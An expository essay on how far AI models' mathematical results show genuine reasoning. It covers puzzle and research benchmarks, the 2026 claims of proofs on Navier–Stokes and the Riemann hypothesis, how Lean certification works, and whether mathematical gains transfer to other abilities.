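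Models' tendency to bluff has lasted longer. *Beyond Benchmarks* also includes a test with 87 false claims based on recent research papers, and it finds that models still frequently claim to prove them. A mathematician may find GPT-5.5 excellent at proving theorems they already know are true, but they have to check its proof if they want to find out whether a statement is true.

### Puzzles of adjustable length

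Olympiad problems cannot show at what length a model's reasoning starts to fail, because they differ in too many other ways. Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, used puzzles they could lengthen without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

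Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles with few disks, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight or nine disks. Near that point they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the full solution method in the prompt made little difference. In another puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. Claude made a mistake after about four moves in a version that takes only 11. Some critics took these results as proof that reasoning models do not reason.

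In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment for the models' failures. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes stopped listing moves to save space. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models answered with very high accuracy.

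The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues now restrict their analysis to fewer than six pairs. Output limits explain much less of the failure. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so the solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens of the 64,000 allowed, and he acknowledges that the models failed well before they reached the limit. He suggests that they chose to stop early, but Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the models typically made a wrong move after about 40 moves, rather than stopping. The programs show that the models could write out the method, a standard programming exercise, but not that they could carry it out step by step. Lawsen also says that he ran too few trials to draw strong statistical conclusions.

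Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so answer length was not an obstacle, but the model still struggled with about eight disks or more. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports that no answers were cut off in its tests with up to eight disks. In River Crossing, however, Gemini reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

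Small errors compound in the Tower of Hanoi as they do in long proofs, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. This can account for much of the collapse in accuracy. A model that makes each move correctly 99 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of solving the puzzle with five disks, 28 percent with seven, 8 percent with eight and 0.003 percent with ten. Compounding errors aren't the whole explanation, because Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before the 50th with 12.

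The puzzles therefore reveal a weakness in carrying out long mechanical procedures. They are poor evidence about whether a model can find a proof, which usually takes far fewer steps but involves more choice at each one. Shojaee and colleagues did not let the models write programs because they wanted to test reasoning without tools. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a mathematician would use a computer to carry out 1,023 identical steps.

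### Unpublished research problems

Olympiad problems are new, but the setters write them for schoolchildren and expect certain techniques. Researchers have therefore tried to test models on unpublished problems that are much more advanced. The best-known collection is FrontierMath, from Epoch AI. More than 70 mathematicians contributed problems, as *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes, and Epoch AI handled them under strict rules to keep them out of training data.

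*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a FrontierMath contributor, reports that models solved about 2 percent of the benchmark's problems when it began in late 2024. The first three tiers eventually contained about 300 problems, from advanced undergraduate to early graduate level. The organisers expected scores to stay below 5 percent for years, but within months they were between 10 and 25 percent. Epoch AI then added Tier 4, whose problems are hard enough to occupy a professional mathematician or a very gifted graduate student.

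When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the one problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

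The scores of 5 percent and 97.6 percent come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's reviewers had found errors in 42 percent of the problems across all four tiers. They revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to figures cited in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026). These corrections cannot explain much of the rise. If 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could get credit for them, a score of 5 percent on the whole set would be about 9 percent on the sound problems, still far below 97.6 percent.

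Each FrontierMath answer is a single exact number, often with 20 digits or more, so a program can grade it and a blind guess will almost certainly be wrong. But a model might calculate several cases, spot a pattern and get the right number without being able to prove that the pattern holds. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes a similar criticism of tests that grade only answers, and quotes earlier research that found models "often arrive at correct answers through incorrect reasoning".

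OpenAI also helped to fund FrontierMath. Keeping problems off the internet protects against accidental contamination, but a developer with its own copy could still train on them. None of this is evidence that OpenAI did so. The best reassurance would be an equally high score, either on problems that only Epoch AI had seen or from a company with no connection to the project.

#### First Proof

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) asked for proofs instead of numerical answers. In February 2026, the 11 mathematicians published ten questions from their own research that they had already answered. Neither the questions nor the answers had been public before. They released the answers in encrypted form, which kept them secret during the test but let the mathematicians show later that they had known them from the start. They gave everyone a week to work on the questions, then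 published their solutions.

The first batch produced no official score. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organisers set no rules for the participants and did not grade the solutions, so someone could have helped a model to find a proof. The organisers used the experience to design a proper benchmark. For the second batch, ten new problems published in June, they tested and graded four systems themselves. These were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs that university teams built using publicly available models.

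*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) singles out First Proof as an independent assessment of AI on "genuinely novel mathematics". The essay also points out that a claim about AI's ability leaves much open unless it specifies the cost, the amount of human supervision, the field and the success rate. First Proof's second batch controls the amount of supervision, but its ten problems are too few to determine the success rate precisely. If a system solved six of them, its true rate on similar problems could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent.

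The contributors also chose problems they had solved, which may be easier than most research questions. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses this by testing models on a random sample of published conjectures. A random sample better represents typical research problems, but the answers may not be known in advance, so grading takes more work.

### Which forms of the objection survive

| Kind of test | What a high score rules out | What it leaves open |
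|---|---|---|
| Altered problems, such as GSM-Symbolic | Memorised answers, and routines that depend on particular details | A routine for that type of problem |
| New problems, such as GSM1k | Memorised answers | Familiar methods, and right answers from faulty arguments |
| Graded proofs of new problems, such as an olympiad | Memorised answers, and right answers from faulty arguments | Techniques learned from similar problems |
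| Unpublished research problems, such as First Proof | Solutions copied from the internet | Private access to the problems, or a published result that nearly solves them |

The leading models have solved new olympiad problems with proofs that experts accepted, so memorised answers do not explain the best results. Contamination is still a good reason to distrust particular scores, such as a small open model's on MATH-500.

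The idea that models only follow familiar routines was plausible in 2024 but is now hard to defend. They still follow some routines, and a model that can win an olympiad medal may still be misled by an irrelevant detail. Karpathy's car-wash question suggests that such mistakes persisted into 2026. These mistakes make models less reliable, but they don't rule out that models reason well on other problems.

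Tests that grade only the answer, including FrontierMath, still can't rule out that a model reached the right answer through a faulty argument. Reading the proofs or having Lean check them would solve this problem, and developers can no longer say that models are too weak for such a test to be useful.

Litt's version of the objection is the strongest. A model may solve an unpublished problem by finding a closely related theorem that the problem's author did not know about. That still takes some reasoning, since the model has to recognise the connection and fill the gap between the theorem and the problem, as mathematicians also do. The dispute is about how large a gap models can fill, which test scores do not measure. Problems that specialists have tried and failed to solve for decades are better evidence, because specialists are more likely to have already found any easy step from a known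 result.

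## The open problems solved in 2026 and what they show

An old open problem is a good test of a model only if nobody has solved it. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in already published papers, and Weil deleted the post. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it did not show that a model could solve problems mathematicians had failed to solve.

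That same month someone did settle another Erdős problem, number 707, with a Lean proof. Lean FRO, which develops Lean, describes the proof as "vibe-coded", meaning that people say what they want and a model writes the code. The model may therefore have done more to translate the proof into Lean than to discover it.

The first clear success with a well-known problem came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that for large *n* this maximum grows more slowly than n^1.01 or any other fixed power above 1. According to PixelMind AI, a little-known website, the model beat the conjectured exponent of 1 by roughly 0.014, a tiny margin but enough to refute a claim about every power above 1. The model used algebraic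 number theory, which specialists in this kind of geometry rarely use. Bloom was among the mathematicians who reviewed and supported the proof.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that compute new coordinates from old ones with polynomial formulas such as x + y². It states that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. Claude found a map that meets this condition but that no polynomial map can undo. Another mathematician had suggested the problem to Alpöge, and several others have since verified the answer, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. A counterexample like this is a specific set of formulas, so people can check it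 by calculation without following a long argument.

### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that nobody can compress, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f,  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f any outside force, such as stirring. The Millennium problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth stays smooth, or its speed can become infinite in finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup.

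The official problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them would win the prize. Under A and B, a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Under C and D, in those same two settings, there is some smooth starting flow and some smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts forever. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof of C and D. The proof leaves A and B open, because flows might still always stay smooth when there is no outside force.

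A force helps because the equation can be used backwards to calculate the force that would produce any chosen flow, even one whose speed becomes infinite. Usually that force becomes infinite as well. OpenAI's system found a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin, in which enormous terms cancel so precisely that the force left over stays smooth. The fluid starts at rest, and its energy stays finite throughout.

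The system consisted of about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then they had exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens, which would take one person more than 700 years to read nonstop at a normal speed. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version of the proof.

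OpenAI's staff chose the problems and gave different versions of each to different groups of agents. One group of nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They also used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. In this account, people managed the search but supplied no mathematical ideas.

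Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. The agents used 300 billion tokens on all the problems they tried, which the programmer Simon Willison calculates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at the same price. These are rough estimates, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

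The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the money.

#### The dispute over credit

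The night before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, published proofs that solutions to the Euler equations and some related equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa began this approach when they realised that the often-overlooked force term might be enough to cause blow-up. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster took up their approach about a year ago and made slow progress with Alpöge and several language models until a breakthrough on 15 August.

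Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress and adopted their method. He also asked whether their drafts, which they had kept in Codex, had played a part. He said that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge works for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

Some of this is undisputed. OpenAI says it began its effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour, which it later realised was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, and it acknowledges that they solved the forced Euler problem first. The two sides disagree about the method. OpenAI wrote that the proofs "differ significantly", whereas Scientific American reports that its Euler proof was completely different but its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. On the drafts, OpenAI first said it could not rule out that anonymised data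 from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system at all, but outsiders have only the company's word for this.

OpenAI's system could have arrived at a similar method without leaked drafts. Its agents could read a stored copy of the internet, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work was public, and some groups of agents had instructions to look for a blowup with a force. The rumour also helped, because news that someone has solved a problem makes a long and expensive attempt on it look worthwhile. Specialists could also see the next step. After the pair's release, Terence Tao wrote that he saw no fundamental obstacle to extending their methods to Navier–Stokes and would not be surprised if enough computing power and help from AI made this possible, according to RMF24's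 *AI pomogła zbliżyć się do rozwiązania słynnego problemu matematycznego*. The step OpenAI's system took was very hard, but it used an approach that people had found.

### The October releases

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a single internal model. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company asked the model to try about 4,000 problems, mostly with one standard prompt that told it to solve each problem even if it was open. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. The model used an average of three hours' worth of computation per solution, far less than the Navier–Stokes effort used.

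One result concerns matrix multiplication, which accounts for much of the world's computing. Multiplying two tables of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about n^ω steps, where ω depends on the method. The model lowered the best known value of ω from about 2.37 to 2.25. For tables with 10,000 rows, that would mean a third as many steps if all else were equal. But such methods have a large fixed overhead that the exponent leaves out, and nobody has yet found a case where the new one is faster in practice.

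The model also proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, though OpenAI did more than give it the standard prompt. The hypothesis says that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) have a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians had long known that no zero has a real part of 1 or more. They could also rule out zeros in a region just below 1, but that region became thinner farther up the complex plane. The model proved that a strip of constant width just below 1 contains no zeros.

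Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that three more claims followed on 26 October. The first is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but the conjecture is that its dimension, a measure of how it fills space at ever finer scales, must still equal that of the whole space. Mathematicians had proved this only in up to three dimensions.

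The second is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Suppose someone must make *n* yes-or-no choices that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts, so each additional choice doubles the work. Cleverer methods reduce the growth, but the hypothesis says that in the worst case the work grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. If OpenAI's model is right, then for every c above zero, some method's work grows more slowly than 2^(cn). That would not settle whether a *fast* method exists, which is the P versus NP problem.

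The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. To solve the Millennium problem, mathematicians must prove both that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. The claimed proof from OpenAI's model covers only existence. The mass gap remains open, so this does not solve the Millennium problem.

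### The announcements of 20 November

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the Riemann hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of the seven challenges. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes below any given number stays as close as possible to the formula that estimates it. Alpöge produced his proof with an unreleased version of Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions.

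Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Stepanov's proof relies on a technique from calculus. The technique turns the polynomial x³ into 3x², but there is no equally useful operation on a number like 12. Alpöge instead used a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end, and warns in a footnote that his account of them "might make zero sense".

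He published only the Lean code, which is 17 million lines long. He said that a full written version would be unreadable and described a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later apologised for a joke about that figure. The closest available cost figure is an estimate in NTV's *Levent Alpöge 1 milyon dolarlık ödülü alabilecek mi?* (2026) that AI companies have spent tens of millions of dollars on computing power for prestigious problems.

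The same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, meaning it stops being smooth, even with no outside force. If they are right, this is a stronger result than OpenAI's. According to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, they released the paper before they had finished editing it because they feared others would publish first. One key step depends on a file of numerical data that they have promised but did not release with the paper, and nobody can fully check the result without it.

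### What Lean certifies and what people must confirm

Lean checks only that a proof establishes its formal statement. People still have to confirm that the statement and the definitions it uses express the intended problem, that the proof makes no extra assumptions, and that no software bug or trick has made the checker accept an invalid proof.

There is unusually good reason to trust the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal statement of it in Lean's library, mathlib, so Alpöge could not have chosen a convenient version. They had also used their definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a known result about primes, which would probably have exposed any serious mistake in the definitions.

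Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files of the proof. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he confirmed that it proves mathlib's statement and uses only the three basic assumptions that Lean normally allows. He also ran it through other proof checkers, one of which accepted it in just over three minutes.

On 21 November, Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, certified both the statement and the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they checked an inert copy of the files so that malicious code in the originals could not interfere. Two of their checking programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The remaining chance of an error is very small. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist,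 said he was 98 or 99 percent certain the proof was correct.

#### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

A written proof can be wrong even when a Lean proof of the same theorem is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. That factorization is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1 while the expression equals 1. The model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted its proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted "the proof" might conclude that the false one was right.

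They then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, but the Lean version uses *m* + 5. The Lean code therefore proves a weaker result and would not reveal a mistake in the paper's stronger claim. Elsewhere, the paper and the code give different bounds on the effect of pressure and prove them with different arguments.

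Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper is wrong, and its claim in the lemma looks sound. The argument breaks the input into waves of frequency k, and with four extra derivatives their contributions shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³. In two dimensions, the sum of these contributions is finite whenever the power is above 2, so the fifth derivative, which raises the power to 4, is not needed.

Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks that the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn why it is true are reading an argument that nobody has certified. Some other Lean proofs from OpenAI have had more serious problems. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* (2026) says that people recently found faults in their statements or assumptions.

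The main results are therefore in quite different states:

| Result | What is public | State of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Paper and Lean proof | Lean accepts the proof; Clay is reviewing it; the paper and the code differ |
| 722 manuscripts of 6 October | All the papers, 127 of them with Lean proofs | OpenAI has withdrawn three papers that had no Lean proof |
| Kakeya and Exponential Time Hypothesis | The model's output | Experts began to study it in late October |
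| Yang–Mills existence | About one million lines of Lean, but not the 1,147-page written proof | Five physicists confirmed that the Lean code matches the problem |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean | Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified the statement and the proof |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | Paper without the numerical data | Nobody can fully check it yet |

The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes the count of Lean proofs from The Economist. Three withdrawals out of 722 suggest a low error rate, but many of the papers run to more than 100 pages and few people can have read them closely. OpenAI chose the five physicists who assessed the Yang–Mills result. Anyone has been able to inspect the Lean code since their verdict on 10 November, so outsiders need not rely on the physicists.

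### How much the results say about general ability

According to NTV, Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay institute, told the BBC that in raw intellectual power there is nothing people can do that these systems cannot. The achievements he was discussing are all in mathematics, so his conclusion assumes that mathematical ability indicates general ability. The achievements could still support that assumption if the models solved the problems with abilities that other work also needs, such as choosing a promising approach, noticing errors and inventing ideas.

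#### The human share

The amount of human guidance varied widely. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI's staff managed the search for the Navier–Stokes proof, and the October model mostly worked from one prompt.

An earlier attempt by Anthropic gives some idea of what an expert adds. In August the company reported that it had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Staff did little more than tell the model to believe in itself and keep going, according to Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*. Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, while 60 other copies vetted its work. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it improved a known result about the share of zeros that must lie on the critical line, where the real part is 1/2. Maynard said there was "no pathway" from any of those approaches to the hypothesis.

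Three months later, Claude had helped to prove it by another route, with Alpöge choosing the direction. This suggests his judgement mattered a great deal, though the comparison was not controlled. Claude itself may have improved, and OpenAI had published new ideas about the zeta function in the meantime. Choosing a direction is also one of the abilities open-ended work needs most.

The October results are the best evidence against the objection that people did the hard part. A standard prompt contains no mathematical insight, and a computer can check the Lean proofs in the 127 papers that have them, without relying on anyone's opinion of the writing. If the Lean statements accurately express the original problems, the model worked out for itself how to solve many problems that specialists had left open, although people had chosen and stated those problems.

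#### Quantity of search

Critics also say that OpenAI used brute force, a charge The Week's *Proof* quotes from Wired. But blind trial and error cannot explain the Navier–Stokes result. If each step of a 100-step proof offered only ten choices, there would be 10^100 possible proofs, and the agents wrote only about 10^11 tokens. They must have been good at judging which ideas to pursue.

But 10,000 agents resemble a research field more than one mathematician, so their success is weaker evidence of what a single copy of the model can do. The Euler proof took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or at most 5,000 agent-hours, compared with as many as 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. The October results took three hours per solution, which suggests that only the hardest problems need huge searches. Noam Brown of OpenAI called the Navier–Stokes work a "very expensive process" but expects such costs to fall,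 according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

A large search is useful only if the system can recognise a good answer when it finds one. According to OpenAI, the agents reached the Navier–Stokes proof before GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version. The agents had apparently recognised that a very difficult argument was correct without a complete formal check. This is some evidence against the view that models succeed only where a program can grade the final answer. It is not conclusive, because the agents could run code and may have used Lean on parts of the argument.

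#### Earlier work

Most of these proofs complete programmes that people had begun. The Navier–Stokes result follows work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the Riemann proof adapts Stepanov's work. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist and mathematician who helped write the official description of the Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious flaws but was very complicated. "If there had been ten Balabans," he said, the work would have been finished by the 1990s.

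On this reading, models have supplied skilled labour where there were too few specialists. That would make them valuable tools (the tool claim), but it is weaker evidence about whether they can start something new. The reading fits the Yang–Mills case well but the unit distance result less well, because in the latter the model brought in methods from a distant field. Mathematicians also build on one another's work, and nobody denies that Stepanov's successors were reasoning when they did so.

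Witten thinks that anyone trying to prove the mass gap has no earlier work comparable to Balaban's to build on, and he guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". If a model proved it soon, the claim that models only finish what people have started would be much harder to defend.

#### Which successes reach the public

Companies choose what to announce. In September OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems and reported a solution to one, although it moved agents off the others before they had spent much time on them. In October its model produced 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of very roughly one in ten. The rate is uncertain because a family may cover several of the original problems.

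A success rate of one in ten on open problems is extraordinary. Selective reporting makes the model's general ability hard to judge, though it does not make any of the proofs less valid. A model that succeeded mainly where existing techniques were nearly sufficient would produce much the same results as one with broader talent that tried each problem only briefly. Specialists could help distinguish these possibilities by comparing the problems the model solved with those it failed to solve, without knowing which were which.

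### Proofs that nobody yet understands

Mathematicians who read a human-written proof normally learn why the theorem is true. Alpöge has a certified proof that he does not fully understand. He admitted on 24 November that the code "is full of garbage", and he expects someone to find a simpler route that makes most of the argument unnecessary. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state.

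Hindustan Times (2026) reports that Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge. Using Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book, Calegari said Alpöge had found the volume with the proof and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the traditional sense. Calegari tells his students that understanding is the goal, and he concluded that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Maynard was "super excited" that the problem had been solved but found the way it happened "slightly unsatisfying". He said that almost everyone had expected the hypothesis to be true, and "we really wanted to know why".

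Conrad's complaint is about how mathematicians should behave, and a badly presented proof can still come from excellent reasoning. But most intellectual jobs also involve explaining one's work, and the models have done much worse at that. In August Alpöge posted a proof of nearly 100 pages, written with Claude, about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the mathematicians behind First Proof, told Quanta Magazine that it was "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Another mathematician had to write a note clarifying the argument. The five physicists on the Yang–Mills committee, who had the written proof, said they did not claim to fully understand it.

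Mathematicians also cannot tell how inventive the Riemann proof is until they have worked out what its 17 million lines contain. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they are fairly sure that solving it requires either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Claude supplied one of those, the proof is strong evidence of the kind of invention that people had thought machines lacked. It may instead have joined known techniques into an argument too long for any person to assemble, which would be impressive in a different way but a weaker sign of general ability.

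Mathematicians may get help from a proof written without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis and had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Understanding AI reports that they are still working through it. If it is correct, mathematicians will be able to compare how a person and a model solved the same problem, and see which ideas each needed.

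## Whether gains in mathematics carry over to other abilities

The proofs of 2026 show how good models have become at mathematics, but not whether they became better at anything else in the process. Researchers have studied this by comparing many models' scores on many tests, and by training models on mathematics alone and then testing them on other subjects.

### Correlations between test scores

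People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman called the factor behind this pattern *g*. Researchers look for the same pattern in AI by treating each language model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Krakauer (2026) does this for 39 models in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. He points out that in psychology "general intelligence" describes how abilities correlate, not just how many someone has.

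The usual tool is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied it to the scores of 77 models on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, among others. The first component, roughly an average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation. The second gave most weight to mathematics and programming, and the first three together accounted for about 97 percent.

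Those models are now old, but Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeats the analysis with newer models and much harder tests. Its first component captures about half of the variation, and every important test has a positive weight in it, including graduate-level science questions (0.30), a programming test (0.29), mock AIME exams (0.28) and the first three tiers of FrontierMath (0.25). Mathematics is part of the common factor, but no more so than science or programming. The indicator claim is true only if mathematics predicts other work *better* than other tests do, and these weights don't support that.

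Epoch AI also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

High correlations can appear without any transfer. Suppose that a model's mathematics score is *s* + *a* and its law score is *s* + *b*. Here *s* depends on the model's size and total training, *a* on its training in mathematics and *b* on its training in law, and the three vary independently. If *a* and *b* have the same variance, the correlation between the two scores is

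var(*s*) / (var(*s*) + var(*a*))

If *s*, the component shared by both scores, has three times the variance of *a*, the component specific to mathematics, the correlation between the mathematics and law scores is 0.75. But further training in mathematics would raise only *a* and leave the law score unchanged.

Size and training seem to correspond to *s*. Within most model families, Ruan and colleagues found that the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Release date has a similar effect. One Epoch AI benchmark covers models from 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. In the example above, comparing only models of similar size and age might cut the variance of *s* to half that of *a*, which would lower the correlation to 0.33.

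### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, began by auditing over 20 open models trained for reasoning. They sorted their tests into three groups: mathematics; "other reasoning", which covers science questions, programming, planning and medical exams; and "non-reasoning", which includes following instructions and answering questions about a passage.

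They measured transfer with a Transferability Index. For each test, they divided the change in score by the score of the model before the training:

relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

They then averaged the relative gains within each group. The index for other reasoning is

TI_other = 100 × (average relative gain in other reasoning) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

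and TI_non is the same for non-reasoning tests. An index of 50 means that the relative gains outside mathematics were half as large as those within it. A negative index means that the model got worse.

The paper lists transfer indices for 15 models. All nine trained by supervised fine-tuning got worse at non-reasoning tests, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning improved. On reasoning tests outside mathematics, 14 of the 15 improved. The abstract's statement that most models "fail to transfer their gains" therefore applies mainly to tasks that need little reasoning.

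The audit is not a fair comparison of training methods. Seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that already followed instructions well, so they had more of that ability to lose, while all six reinforcement learning models started from base models. Some of the models had also trained on more than mathematics.

Huan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model with 14 billion weights, using about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), using only the final answers. They trained another by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on solutions that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had written in its "thinking" mode, keeping only those that reached the right answer.

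| Test | Base model | After RLVR | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
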